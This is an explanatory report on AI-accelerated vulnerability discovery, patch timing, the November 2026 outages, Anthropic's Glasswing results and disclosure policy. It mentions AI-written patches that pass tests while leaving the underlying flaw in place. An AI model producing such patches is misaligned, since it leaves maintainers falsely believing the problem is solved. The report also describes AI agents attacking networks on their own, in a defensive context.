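An organization that ran every program in the world and patched every flaw within a day would have patched about 315 flaws a day up to mid-November, of which four or five mattered.

The 1,400 is a rough figure. By the end of 2025, attackers had used only about 1% of the flaws published that year, according to VulnCheck (2026), and later attacks will raise that share. Even if the share holds steady, attackers will use twice as many flaws if the total doubles. CISA's much shorter list grew more slowly, gaining 324 flaws by November 27, 45% more than in 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026).

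Flaws found with AI don't seem to be unusually dangerous. Garrity counted 1,061 of them in the first half of 2026, and attackers had used 14, or 1.3%.

Suppose that 2,000 of the year's flaws affect programs the hospital group runs, and that attackers use the same 1.4% of those, or 28. Patching each of the 2,000 within a day would mean about 44 emergencies a week. If the group knew in advance which 28 attackers would use, it would have about two emergencies every three weeks, which a small team could manage. Nearly all the effort of patching everything at once is therefore wasted, but the group can't tell beforehand which patches could wait.

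### How well urgency scores work

The best-known score, CVSS, rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker could use it and how much damage that would do. It doesn't estimate whether anyone will try. A ColdFusion flaw in Adobe's December release scored 10, though Adobe knew of no attacks on it. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, argued that teams also need to know whether attackers are using a flaw, whether they can reach the machine, and how much the business depends on it.

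EPSS, a newer score, estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, the association of security teams that publishes both EPSS and CVSS, compared the two on flaws recorded up to October 2023. Patching every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have covered 57% of all flaws, including 82% of those that attackers used in the following month, but attackers used only about 4% of the flaws in that group. Patching every flaw with an EPSS estimate of 10% or more would have covered under 3% of all flaws, and attackers used about 65% of the flaws in that group.

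EPSS saves a lot of work, but that second rule would have missed more than a third of the attacked flaws. Much of its success probably also comes from old flaws that attackers were already using. On the day a new flaw comes out, when the hospital group has to decide whether to call an emergency, the score is based on much less information.

A published exploit is another clue to which flaws attackers will use, but an unreliable one. VulnCheck found exploits for more than 10,000 of the flaws published in 2025, about a fifth of the total. Attackers had used only about 480 of that year's flaws by the end of the year, so even if all of those had published exploits, fewer than 5% of the flaws with exploits came under attack. Many of the exploits were AI-written code that didn't work.

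Because attacked flaws are so rare, even a very good score raises many false alarms. Suppose one correctly flags 90% of the flaws that attackers will use and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. For the hospital group's 2,000 flaws, it would flag:

- 0.9 × 28 ≈ 25 flaws that attackers use
- 0.1 × 1,972 ≈ 197 flaws that they don't

Only about one alarm in nine is real, and the score misses three flaws that attackers use. Still, the group now has five emergencies a week instead of 44.

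Waiting for CISA to list a flaw avoids most false alarms, but by then somebody has already been attacked. According to Abbasi, organizations that didn't wait fixed 63.7 million cases in 2025, 30% more than the year before. But the total number of cases grew faster, so the share fixed before listing fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

The supply of scores is also under strain. The US government's vulnerability database no longer analyzes every flaw and now chooses which ones to analyze by risk, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*. AI may also make the scores less accurate. EPSS learns from past attacks, when attackers left many flaws alone because an exploit would have taken a specialist weeks. Mythos Preview has already triggered Windows flaws that Microsoft didn't expect attackers to use. If attackers start using such flaws, the scores will reflect the change only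 after the first victims have been attacked.

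## What goes wrong when fixes are rushed?

A patch can bring down the system it is meant to protect, and an organization that cuts testing short is more likely to discover the fault on a live system. By early December 2026, nobody had publicly tied any of the large US outages in November to a particular security patch, although the outages had seemed to fit this pattern. The most disruptive one, which halted nearly all departing US flights, started with the installation of a router.

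### How a patch breaks a working system

The company that makes Frontdesk tests each patch before releasing it, but it can't test every clinic's setup. Twenty on-off settings would allow about a million combinations, not counting the printers and record systems that clinics connect to the program. The journalist Nicole Perlroth told Thompson (2026), in *Why Everything Is Suddenly Breaking All at Once*, that organizations install patches in "bespoke environments" and that usually something breaks. "Usually" is surely too strong, since most computers install their monthly updates without trouble, but a large organization has many more places where something can go wrong.

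A patch can also work as intended and still do damage. Suppose the hospital group has a small program that texts patients a reminder the day before each appointment. The program uses an ordinary patient's login, which can read everybody's appointments because Frontdesk never checks whether a patient is allowed to see them. The patch adds that check, and the reminders stop that night without an error message. The group finds out a week later, when more patients than usual fail to turn up.

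Organizations in a hurry also install many patches together. If each of 30 patches has a 1% chance of breaking something, the chance that at least one does is about 26%:

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26

Installing the 30 patches one at a time over a month wouldn't lower that figure, but when something broke, the staff would know which patch to remove. If they install all 30 in one night, they may have to remove half of them, test the system, and repeat the process about five times to find the faulty one. Patches can also conflict with each other, and 30 patches make 435 possible pairs.

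Even a faultless patch can cause an outage, because servers often have to restart to install it. Suppose the group's 40 Frontdesk servers can each handle 100 requests a minute, and patients send 3,200 a minute. Normally each server gets 80. If the group restarts eight servers at once, the other 32 are at their limit. If one of those fails, the remaining 31 get about 103 requests each and begin to fail too. Servers that come back online may fail again, because they have to handle a backlog as well as new requests from patients who have pressed the button again. Engineers call this a *cascading failure*. Old systems are especially prone to it when they carry more traffic than their designers planned for and have few spare machines.

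The best-known bad update came before the hacking models of 2026. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers new rules for detecting attacks. One rule made CrowdStrike's program look for a 21st value in a list of 20, which crashed Windows. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already crashed about 8.5 million computers. Airlines canceled thousands of flights. Staff had to repair many of the computers by hand, because a computer that crashes at startup may not stay on long enough to download a repair.

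CrowdStrike's update added detection rules rather than patching a flaw, but it spread as fast as patches would have to if Wong's 30-minute forecast came true. CrowdStrike sent it to all its customers at once, without trying it on a small group first. A faulty patch sent out the same way could break millions of computers within half an hour.

### Six days in November 2026

| Date | What failed | Cause given in public |
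|---|---|---|
| November 12–13 | Microsoft's email and other online services | A hidden defect in Windows, exposed by heavy load |
| November 13 | Nearly all departing US flights | A router installation that flooded an old network |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase and other banks | Software bugs |
| November 17 | The classified internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA) | "Scheduled routine maintenance" |

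The accounts disagree about when the banks had trouble. Thompson, writing on Thursday, November 19, dated it to Tuesday. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026), an Axios article published that Tuesday, dates it to Monday, November 16. So did a list Perlroth posted the same day, according to Raw Story's *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (2026). Monday is the safer date because two accounts written the next day agree on it, although some customers may still have had problems on Tuesday. Chase said an internal bug had delayed transactions involving other banks, which could explain why those banks' customers noticed.

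Microsoft's outage left people without email for almost 24 hours, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces it to a defect in the servers that pass traffic to its email service. The defect was specific to how those servers were set up, so ordinary Windows computers did not have it. On November 12, Microsoft had taken some servers out of use for planned maintenance and moved traffic from its Teams chat service onto the rest, and North American demand was at its peak. According to the report, all three conditions were normal and would not have disrupted service without the defect. When servers stopped responding, the system automatically moved their traffic elsewhere, and the failure spread much as in the Frontdesk example.

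Planned maintenance can include installing patches, so patching may have contributed to the outage by reducing the number of working servers. But the defect was months old, and Kelly (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage*, called it a "previously-encountered bug". If Microsoft had already encountered the bug but not yet removed it everywhere, slow repair contributed to the outage at least as much as rushed repair did.

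### The router in Arkansas

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide from about 3:30 p.m. to 8:15 p.m. Eastern time on November 13. Its statement, in Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop*, described about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds. Most modern websites could easily handle that rate, which is at most 250 a second, but on the FAA's old network it disrupted radar and radio at 17 of the 22 centers that direct high-altitude traffic. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air, and all landed safely. The disruption affected 1.5 million passengers over three days, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026).

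Most of the articles linking the outages to AI came out while the cause was still unclear. On December 1, FAA head Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee that the preliminary cause was the "bad installation" of a router, according to ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026). A fault in a fiber-optic line kept the device from configuring itself. Inquisitr's *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused nationwide ground stop* (2026) reports Bedford's account that the technician "forced it through" and that this set off the flood on a backup copper line.

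The companies involved dispute who was to blame. L3Harris (2026), the contractor that runs the network and installed the device, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent switch from copper to fiber. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made the device, responded that the device had performed "exactly as it was configured and did not fail" (Burke's *L3Harris Technologies* (2026)). Each account suits the company that gave it, and neither involves a security patch or AI. The day after Bedford testified, the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, told Congress that the department needed to watch its contractors more closely (Scripps News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* (2026)).

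The accident still has a lesson for anyone in a hurry to patch. Officials said that technicians had installed the same kind of device at least 68 times without problems, though one put in a few weeks earlier in Texas had also malfunctioned. Even a perfect record of 68 would have been weak evidence of safety. If each installation had a 1% chance of going wrong, 68 in a row would succeed about half the time:

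0.99⁶⁸ ≈ 0.50

There had also been a more specific warning. Technicians had tried to install the device at the same site on October 21 and failed.

### Did AI-driven patching cause the outages?

Perlroth's list was part of a long thread on X arguing that AI was finding so many flaws, and attackers were using them so soon, that organizations were rushing out updates and breaking things. Perlroth wrote only that what she was hearing did not contradict the message that faulty updates had caused most of the trouble. That evening the Washington Sun reported that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress much the same. They had reportedly been trying to close gaps that AI models had found, and the fixes had "temporarily overwhelmed the systems". A congressional official told the paper, "They're trying to push through a lot of patches all at once".

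*Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI That Caused* (Tangermann, 2026) treated this as a confession that AI caused the outages, but it is much weaker than that. The Sun relied on three anonymous sources, and the published summaries name no patch and no system that a patch broke. Bank executives also have some reason to prefer this explanation, because hurrying to protect customers from AI sounds better than making an ordinary mistake. If Tangermann's claim also covers the halt to flights, the later testimony contradicts it.

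The report is most believable about the NSA. Installing patches is a normal part of "scheduled routine maintenance", so the agency's public statement and the anonymous one could both be true. The same goes for the banks, since a faulty patch is one kind of software bug. But neither statement is specific enough to show that this happened.

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said on the Tuesday, with "98 percent certainty", that the trouble was not a cyberattack, and blamed new technology on top of very old computers. The day before, he had suggested that AI systems able to write and change code might be contributing. *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Konkel, 2026) reports that FAA officials also saw no sign of an attack, or of a link with Microsoft's outage. Ruling out an attack doesn't tell us whether a rushed patch, bad AI-written code or an ordinary accident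 was responsible.

Walker judged that the outages were probably unconnected. The article says that most of them "have been attributed to software patching", but the causes it lists for Chase, United Airlines, the FAA and Microsoft don't mention patches. United, which briefly delayed its departing flights on November 16, had blamed only "a technology problem". Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the outages were cascading failures of a kind that has happened for decades, and that they had nothing to do with AI-written code.

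Walker's figures support the case for coincidence. Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services, received nearly six million US reports in the week to November 16, the most in a year. Yet it counted only three major outages in the past 30 days, compared with a typical five. If major outages happen independently at a rate of five every 30 days, about one week in nine will have three or more by chance. So a cluster like this one is not surprising in itself, although these outages affected an unusually large number of people.

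None of this shows that hurried patching is harmless. Organizations installed far more patches in 2026 than in 2025, so even if each patch was as reliable as before, patches probably caused more failures in total. *Bugmageddon?*, the November survey of the surge in flaws, reasonably suspected patches. But testing that suspicion would require incident reports that identify the failed change, or a comparison of how often patches caused failures in each year. Microsoft and the FAA have given detailed explanations, and neither blamed a security patch.

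### Choosing when to patch

Somebody at the hospital group still has to choose a day to install the next patch. Waiting gives attackers more time, but it also gives other customers time to discover that the patch is faulty, and gives its maker time to correct it. If the group waits *t* days, its expected cost is:

cost(*t*) = A(*t*) × cost of an attack + B(*t*) × cost of a breakage

A(*t*) is the chance that somebody attacks the group through the flaw before the group patches it, and it rises with time. B(*t*) is the chance that the patch breaks something when the group installs it, and it falls with time. The best delay minimizes the total expected cost. At that point, waiting slightly longer would add as much to the expected cost of attacks as it would save on breakages.

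Suppose an attack and a breakage would each cost $1 million. If the group patches at once, there is a 4% chance of a breakage, so the expected cost is $40,000. Waiting a week cuts that chance to 1%. For an obscure flaw, the week might add a 0.5% chance of an attack, making the expected cost $15,000. For a flaw that attackers are already using, the week might add a 10% chance, making the expected cost $110,000. The table gives invented figures for some other delays.

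| Delay | Chance of breakage | Chance of attack, obscure flaw | Expected cost | Chance of attack, urgent flaw | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0% | $40,000 | 0% | $40,000 |
| 1 day | 3% | 0.1% | $31,000 | 3% | $60,000 |
| 3 days | 2% | 0.2% | $22,000 | 6% | $80,000 |
| 7 days | 1% | 0.5% | $15,000 | 10% | $110,000 |
| 30 days | 0.9% | 2% | $29,000 | 20% | $209,000 |

The group should patch the urgent flaw at once, even though patching immediately carries the highest risk of breaking something. It should wait a week to patch the obscure flaw, by which time most of that risk has passed.

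If a breakage and an attack would cost the same, waiting a week is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of a breakage by more than it raises the chance of an attack. Here it lowers the chance of a breakage by three percentage points. Attackers are known to have used only about 1.4% of published flaws, and they don't reach every organization that has the affected software. If the group knows nothing else about a flaw, a week's delay therefore probably raises the chance of an attack by well under 1.4 points, so the group should wait.

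The answer depends heavily on the costs. If stolen patient records would cost $10 million and a day without online booking would cost $1 million, the limit falls from three percentage points to 0.3. Waiting a week to patch the obscure flaw would then cost $60,000 on average, compared with $40,000 for patching at once. So a hospital and a hobby website can have good reasons to patch the same flaw on different days.

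The choice of when to patch depends on how much extra risk each day of waiting adds, not on attacks that began before the patch was out. That extra risk can still be large for a zero-day once it becomes public. Faster exploit-building raises A(*t*) in the first days, which favors patching sooner, but only for flaws that attackers want to use.

### Ten days or 30

In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (2002), Steve Beattie and colleagues weighed the risk of a break-in against the risk of a bad patch to work out the best time to install one. They examined the histories of more than a hundred vulnerabilities and treated a patch's later revision or withdrawal by its maker as a sign that it was faulty. They estimated that good times to install a patch were about 10 and 30 days after its release.

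Those figures suited the internet of 2002. Anyone who followed the ten-day rule for PaperCut would have been exposed to the whole campaign, which began on the fourth day and ended by the seventh. A website owner who waited that long to patch PHP would still have been vulnerable when attacks first succeeded against decoys.

For most other flaws, ten days may still be reasonable because, as far as anyone knows, attackers never use them. The risk of installing a faulty patch has also changed since 2002, though there is less evidence about this. Software makers can now test patches automatically, which should make each one safer, but they also release many more at a time, and some write them in a hurry. If people now discover faulty patches within two days instead of ten, there is less reason to wait, however fast attackers are.

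### What the model omits

The biggest practical difficulty is that nobody knows the chances. The 4% and 10% in the example are invented, and a real security team would also have to guess. The model is still useful because the team only has to decide whether the extra risk of attack is above or below the limit, which will be clear for many flaws.

In the model, a patch also becomes safer with time, but this happens only if somebody uses the time to learn something. Technicians in Arkansas had 23 days between their first failed attempt and the one that stopped the flights, but they installed the router while the line was still faulty. Similarly, if every hospital waits a week for the others to try a patch first, they all install it on day 7 knowing no more than they did on day 0.

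A single figure for each kind of harm hides how much the harms vary. Staff can often undo a bad patch within an hour, but nobody can take back stolen medical records. Some faulty updates do much more damage, as CrowdStrike's customers found, and in a hospital either a bad patch or a breach can endanger patients. Much of the harm may also fall on people outside the organization, so an organization that counts only its own losses may take more risk than the public would want, whether by rushing patches or delaying them.

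The formula also handles only one patch at a time. The hospital group may have 40 to install this week, with the same four people to test them, so hurrying one means neglecting another. If the group installs them together, the chance of a breakage is higher than the figure for any single patch. The group can choose only a date in this model, but in practice it could also patch a few servers first or switch off the part of the program that attackers need.

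## What can defenders do when patching is too slow?

Defenders can find flaws before attackers do, release patches in ways that give attackers less of a head start, and limit what an intruder can reach. The last helps most against very fast attacks, because it works even when defenders don't know about the flaw. AI has made flaws much easier to find, but in volunteer-run software it has so far produced many more reports than patches.

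### Finding flaws first

The company that makes Frontdesk could have used an AI model to find the missing check in its code before any outsider did. Clinics would still have had to install the patch, and thieves could still have compared the two versions, but they would have started on day 0 instead of ten days earlier. If the company ran Frontdesk on its own servers, it could have repaired every clinic's copy itself. Anthropic has that kind of control over its internal systems, where it says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026).

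Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7 to give defenders early use of Claude Mythos Preview. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reported that about 50 partners had scanned their own code and found more than 10,000 flaws by early June. According to Anthropic, one release from Palo Alto Networks then contained over five times as many patches as usual. The Next Web reported that Oracle had moved from quarterly to monthly patches. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counted about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws that notable organizations disclosed in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Companies have little reason to publish serious flaws that don't exist, so the increase is good evidence that AI finds real ones.

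### What Anthropic's ledger shows

Anthropic also scans open-source software and reports what it finds to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. It publishes the totals on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Findings as of November 2, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
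| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers, without the outside check.

Patrick Garrity judged the project much more harshly in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Garrity found that only 217 entries in Anthropic's public ledger of findings were marked as fixed, and called this a "staggering failure". *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had been sent to maintainers but not marked as fixed.

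Anthropic hadn't answered Poireault's request for comment by publication, but its dashboard gives the higher figure, 629. Cornelißen (2026) compared the two counts in *Glasswing* and found both accurate. The 629 includes every reported flaw that maintainers have patched, even if they never replied to the report, while the 217 covers only entries with the status "fixed".

The choice of count affects the trend even more than it affects the total. Garrity wrote that Anthropic had recorded only 15 more fixes since early September. But the dashboard's figure rose by 208 in about the same period, from 421 when Garrity (2026) checked it that month for *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Even on the higher count, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Many had not had long to do so, since more than half of the 4,866 unfixed reports appeared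 in the ledger after early September.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. The ledger's roughly 1,650 duplicates are therefore not a sign that other people were finding the flaws first, although Garrity also read them that way. Maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them, which is better evidence of delay.

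Garrity credits Anthropic with 442 published CVEs. Attackers have exploited two of them, which he sees as a reason to doubt that the flaws were very dangerous. At the usual rate of 1.4%, they would have exploited about six, but most of these flaws are only months old. The ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products, so it covers the part of Glasswing where the fewest people are paid to write patches.

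### Why so few patches?

Somebody has to check each report before writing a patch. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. The new service, OSS Scanner, scans a project's code for free and removes Anthropic's bottleneck by sending the findings straight to the project's maintainers to check.

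The experience of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, suggests how much work that can be. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34, he judged 19 not to be vulnerabilities and six to be minor, with nine undecided. The security firms' 94.2% confirmation rate covers only the findings they checked, so it is a poor guide to such reports. But Stenberg also credited Anthropic with finding a significant flaw that curl fixed in October, according to DIGIT's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Excels at Finding Flaws. Fixes?* (2026).

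Maintainers can't rely on Claude's severity ratings to decide what to check first. Garrity found in September that, of the flaws both had rated, 91.5% were high or critical by Claude's ratings and 51.3% by the maintainers'.

Cornelißen runs a smaller AI search for flaws that checks every finding and attaches a demonstration the maintainer can repeat. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. It averages eight reports per project and Anthropic averages seven and a half, so that number doesn't explain the difference in fix rates. Careful checking may explain it, though Cornelißen may also have picked projects that respond quickly.

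AI can write patches too, but it has been less reliable at that. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 patch six complex, serious flaws. The models seldom blocked every known way to exploit a flaw without changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying mistake in place. Such a patch can be worse than none, because the maintainer thinks the problem is solved. Newer models may do better.

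### Do record patch totals help defenders?

Schneier called Microsoft's record release in September "a good example of AI helping the defenders more than the attackers". He expects the number of flaws found to keep rising as models improve, and then to fall as fewer remain. Nobody knows how soon that will happen, and programmers keep adding new flaws.

However, a patch protects only those who install it, and Schneier expects attackers to turn patches into exploits as soon as they come out. Replying to the post, Frank Rietta partly disagreed with Schneier for this reason. In Rietta's experience, a development team that patches within a week is very fast.

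Each new Frontdesk patch removes a flaw that attackers might have found anyway, but it also reveals that flaw to them, and the hospital group takes 20 days to install the patch. The patch makes the group safer overall only if, without it, attackers would have been more likely to find the flaw and use it against the group than they are to do so during those 20 days. Better models make attackers more likely to find flaws on their own, which supports Schneier's view. But organizations that patch quickly get most of the benefit, and slow ones bear most of the added risk.

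### Keeping the strongest models from attackers

When Anthropic began testing Mythos Preview in April, it said no company had safeguards good enough to release such a model widely, according to Techzine. Restricting access gives chosen defenders time to search their code before attackers have an equally good tool. It doesn't help a small company like Frontdesk's maker unless that company can get access too. Anthropic has since widened access. In October, Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reported that the company had merged Glasswing and its program for vetted security professionals into three tiers.

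The head start was short. By October, about six months after Glasswing began, Ament and colleagues had built working attacks on Firefox with the open-weight model GLM 5.3. That model may still be weaker than Mythos Preview at other tasks, but an attacker only needs a model that can exploit the flaw. Microsoft can repair a lot of code in six months, but a hospital might not finish replacing one old system.

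### How long should a flaw stay secret?

An embargo gives a software maker time to write a patch, but it works only while nobody else finds the flaw. Anthropic said in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that it was seeing more flaws found independently by several people, and it shortened its disclosure deadlines for flaws it reports from January 1, 2027 onward.

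| Anthropic's deadline | Old | New |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a high- or critical-severity flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publishing any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Asking an outside coordinator to help if a maintainer doesn't answer | 30 days | 15 days |
| Publishing full details after a patch is available | 45 days | 30 days |
| Publishing a flaw already under attack | 7 days | 7 days |

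Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for zero-days, will shorten its disclosure deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026).

Suppose attackers have a 10% chance each month of finding a particular secret flaw. Their chance over 90 days is about 27%:

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27

Over 30 days it is 10%, so the shorter deadline looks much safer. But some makers won't finish in 30 days, and if the finder publishes anyway, attackers will know about a flaw that has no patch. If a share *m* of makers miss the 30-day deadline but would have met the 90-day one, the chance that attackers learn of the flaw before its patch is:

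*m* + (1 − *m*) × 0.1

This reaches 27% when *m* is about 0.19, so in this example the shorter deadline helps only if fewer than about one in five makers miss it. The real limit should be lower, because publication informs every attacker at once, while an independent discovery may inform only one.

Anthropic will agree on longer disclosure timelines for software that is hard to update, such as in critical infrastructure, and for flaws in internet standards. It is also giving maintainers 30 more days to fix serious flaws that have already passed the old deadline. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) points out that the old deadline was three times as long as the new one.

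### Who should hear about a flaw early?

Telling more companies about a flaw lets more of them prepare, but it also makes a leak more likely. If each company has a 1% chance of leaking, telling ten gives about a 10% chance of a leak, and telling 50 gives about 40%. It makes sense to first tell the companies that can protect many others, such as large hosting firms and companies that filter web traffic.

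*Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit* (Space Rogue, 2026) described the benefits of early warning. In November, Space Rogue's employer, the security company Semgrep, learned of a serious flaw about a day before its planned disclosure. Semgrep used the time to add protections to its product and write notices for customers. Then another company published a blog post on the flaw about six hours early, before the patch was out. PHP's embargo had broken in a similar way the month before. After that, *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026) argued that AI's speed can't replace a disclosure process based on trust between people.

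Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, doubts that ordinary embargoes in open-source software still give defenders extra time. Since October 26, curl has taken reports of low- and medium-severity flaws in public, like other bug reports, instead of under embargo. Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, urged other projects to adopt something similar, because maintainers get more reports than they can handle and private handling adds work. The policy lets attackers read about a flaw before its patch exists. That risk may be worth taking for minor flaws, but Dick O'Brien of Symantec warns that AI models can combine several of them into a serious attack, according to Coker.

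### Getting the patch out

A software maker can release a patch before explaining the flaw it fixes, but AI agents can often work out the flaw from the patch. The delay also leaves defenders without the details they need to write filters or look for signs of an attack. For open-source software, publishing the repair and the finished update at the same time helps more, because attackers don't see the repair weeks before users can install it.

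Automatic updates remove the weeks of waiting inside each organization. The maker can limit the harm from a faulty update by installing it in stages. Suppose Frontdesk's maker updates 40 of its 4,000 clinics first, another 400 after ten minutes and the rest after 20. If the patch crashes the program immediately, only 40 clinics lose online booking, but if it silently stops the appointment reminders, all 4,000 will have it long before anyone notices. Automatic updates also require every clinic to trust the maker's update system, because a thief who takes over that system could send malicious code to all of them.

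Volunteer maintainers need time as well as tools. Anthropic says it includes a suggested patch with its reports where possible, agrees on a pace before sending many reports to one project, and offers eligible maintainers six months of its Claude Ultra plan for free. The patches and the free plan should help maintainers write and test code. But they still have to understand each change, and for many volunteers that means giving up evenings.

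### Blocking an attack without a patch

A web application firewall blocks requests that match known attacks. A Cloudflare filter of this kind protected one target in the PaperCut campaign. A provider can protect thousands of customers within minutes by adding one rule, without restarting their servers.

A filter would do much less for Frontdesk. A thief's request for somebody else's appointment looks just like a patient's request for their own, and the filter has no record of whose appointment is whose. It could block anyone who requests hundreds of appointments a minute, but a thief could slow down to one a minute and spread the requests across many addresses. Strict rules can also block real patients.

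Disconnecting a system from the internet stops all attacks from there if somebody does it in time. The hospital group, for example, could switch off online booking for a day or two. The group could also permanently restrict Frontdesk's administration page to computers inside the hospital. This would disrupt much less because patients never use that page, but an intruder already inside the hospital's network could still reach it.

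### Containing an intruder

At a conference in November, O'Brien argued that organizations "can't patch their way out of AI", as Coker reported. He advised them to assume that attackers will exploit a flaw, and to measure how quickly they can limit the damage instead of how quickly they patch. His case relied partly on Zero Day Clock's forecast of a one-minute window in 2027, which is weak evidence. The advice is sound without the forecast, because attackers have used zero-days for decades.

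O'Brien listed five measures: blocking suspicious behavior, allowing only approved programs to run, giving every AI agent and access token only the rights it needs, inspecting data before it leaves a device, and tying each agent's actions to a named person. Symantec sells products for several of these. The measures take work to maintain. If a hospital allows only approved programs, for instance, someone has to approve each new version, which can delay the next patch.

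In the Frontdesk example, the booking server needs to read appointments but not medical records, so its account should have limited rights that don't include opening those records. The server also doesn't need to connect to the scanners or the payroll system, so it can sit on a separate network, with an internal firewall blocking those connections. A thief who breaks in then gets the appointments and little else. PaperCut's print servers had much broader rights, yet the agents took full control of only a few victims' networks. Nobody knows how much of that was due to good defenses.

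Separating networks is slow and expensive in an old hospital, where staff may not know which systems depend on each other. A wrong network rule can cut off a laboratory, just as a bad patch can. But the hospital can plan and test the changes without having to race an attacker.

Detection helps only if a response follows soon after the alarm. O'Brien described a September attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure in which AI agents worked independently after the break-in. The institute detected the attack after 19 minutes, but its response began 19 hours later and took another nine hours to contain the threat. Instant detection would have saved only 19 minutes, while automatically isolating the affected machine could have saved most of a day. Automatic isolation would also sometimes cut off a healthy machine, so a hospital might allow it for office computers but not for those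 that monitor patients.

Backups let an organization rebuild after ransomware or sabotage, if the attackers can't reach the backups and staff have practiced restoring them. A copy made after the break-in may contain a backdoor the intruder left. Restoring the unpatched program also restores the flaw, and a backup can't make stolen records private again.

### The open letter and government measures

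On August 27, the day PaperCut disclosed its flaws, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 others warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge* reported nearly 130 signatories, including Google.

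OpenAI's letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* asked every organization to treat security as an emergency and to use mitigations where patching would interrupt essential services. It asked security companies to give critical infrastructure hands-on help, governments to fund defenses for services that can't afford them, and AI companies to provide money, training and access to models. Many signatories sell the tools the letter recommends, though the advice may still be right.

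Some later steps are consistent with the letter, including Anthropic's free scanning service in October and the shorter disclosure deadlines in November. But the letter may not have caused them, since Glasswing was already under way in April. The letter also sets no amounts or dates, so it is hard to hold any signatory to a promise.

Governments have mostly changed the rules on patching and reporting. CISA's June directive, with its three-day deadlines, is the clearest response to AI in the United States. VulnCheck also linked the backlog of reports to an executive order on AI innovation and security. From September 11, 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, passed in 2024, requires software makers to tell the authorities about a flaw under attack within 24 hours of learning of it. That gives officials time to warn others but also means more people know about a flaw that may not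 have a patch yet.

### Defenses for a window of 30 minutes or less

| Defense | Attack 30 minutes after the patch | Attack before disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic updates | Work if they finish within 30 minutes | Can't help until a patch exists |
| New filter rules | Work if a provider adds them at once | Need a warning about the flaw |
| Switching off a system | Works if automatic or someone is on duty | Needs a warning about the flaw |
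| Keeping a system off the internet | Blocks direct attacks from outside | Blocks direct attacks from outside |
| Limited rights and separate networks | Reduce the damage | Reduce the damage |
| Detection with automatic response | Works if the intruder's behavior stands out | Works if the intruder's behavior stands out |
| Protected backups | Restore systems but not privacy | Restore systems but not privacy |

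Early flaw-finding isn't in the table because it is preventive. If the software's maker finds and patches a flaw before attackers find it, there is no attack before disclosure, but releasing the patch still starts the 30-minute race.

Suppose the hospital group has limited Frontdesk's rights, separated its network and set up an automatic response. If a thief breaks in ten days before disclosure, the medical records and scanners should be much harder to reach, and the group may notice when the server starts copying unusual amounts of data. But Frontdesk has to read the appointments to work, so a thief who controls it can read them too.

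## Can AI hack everything?

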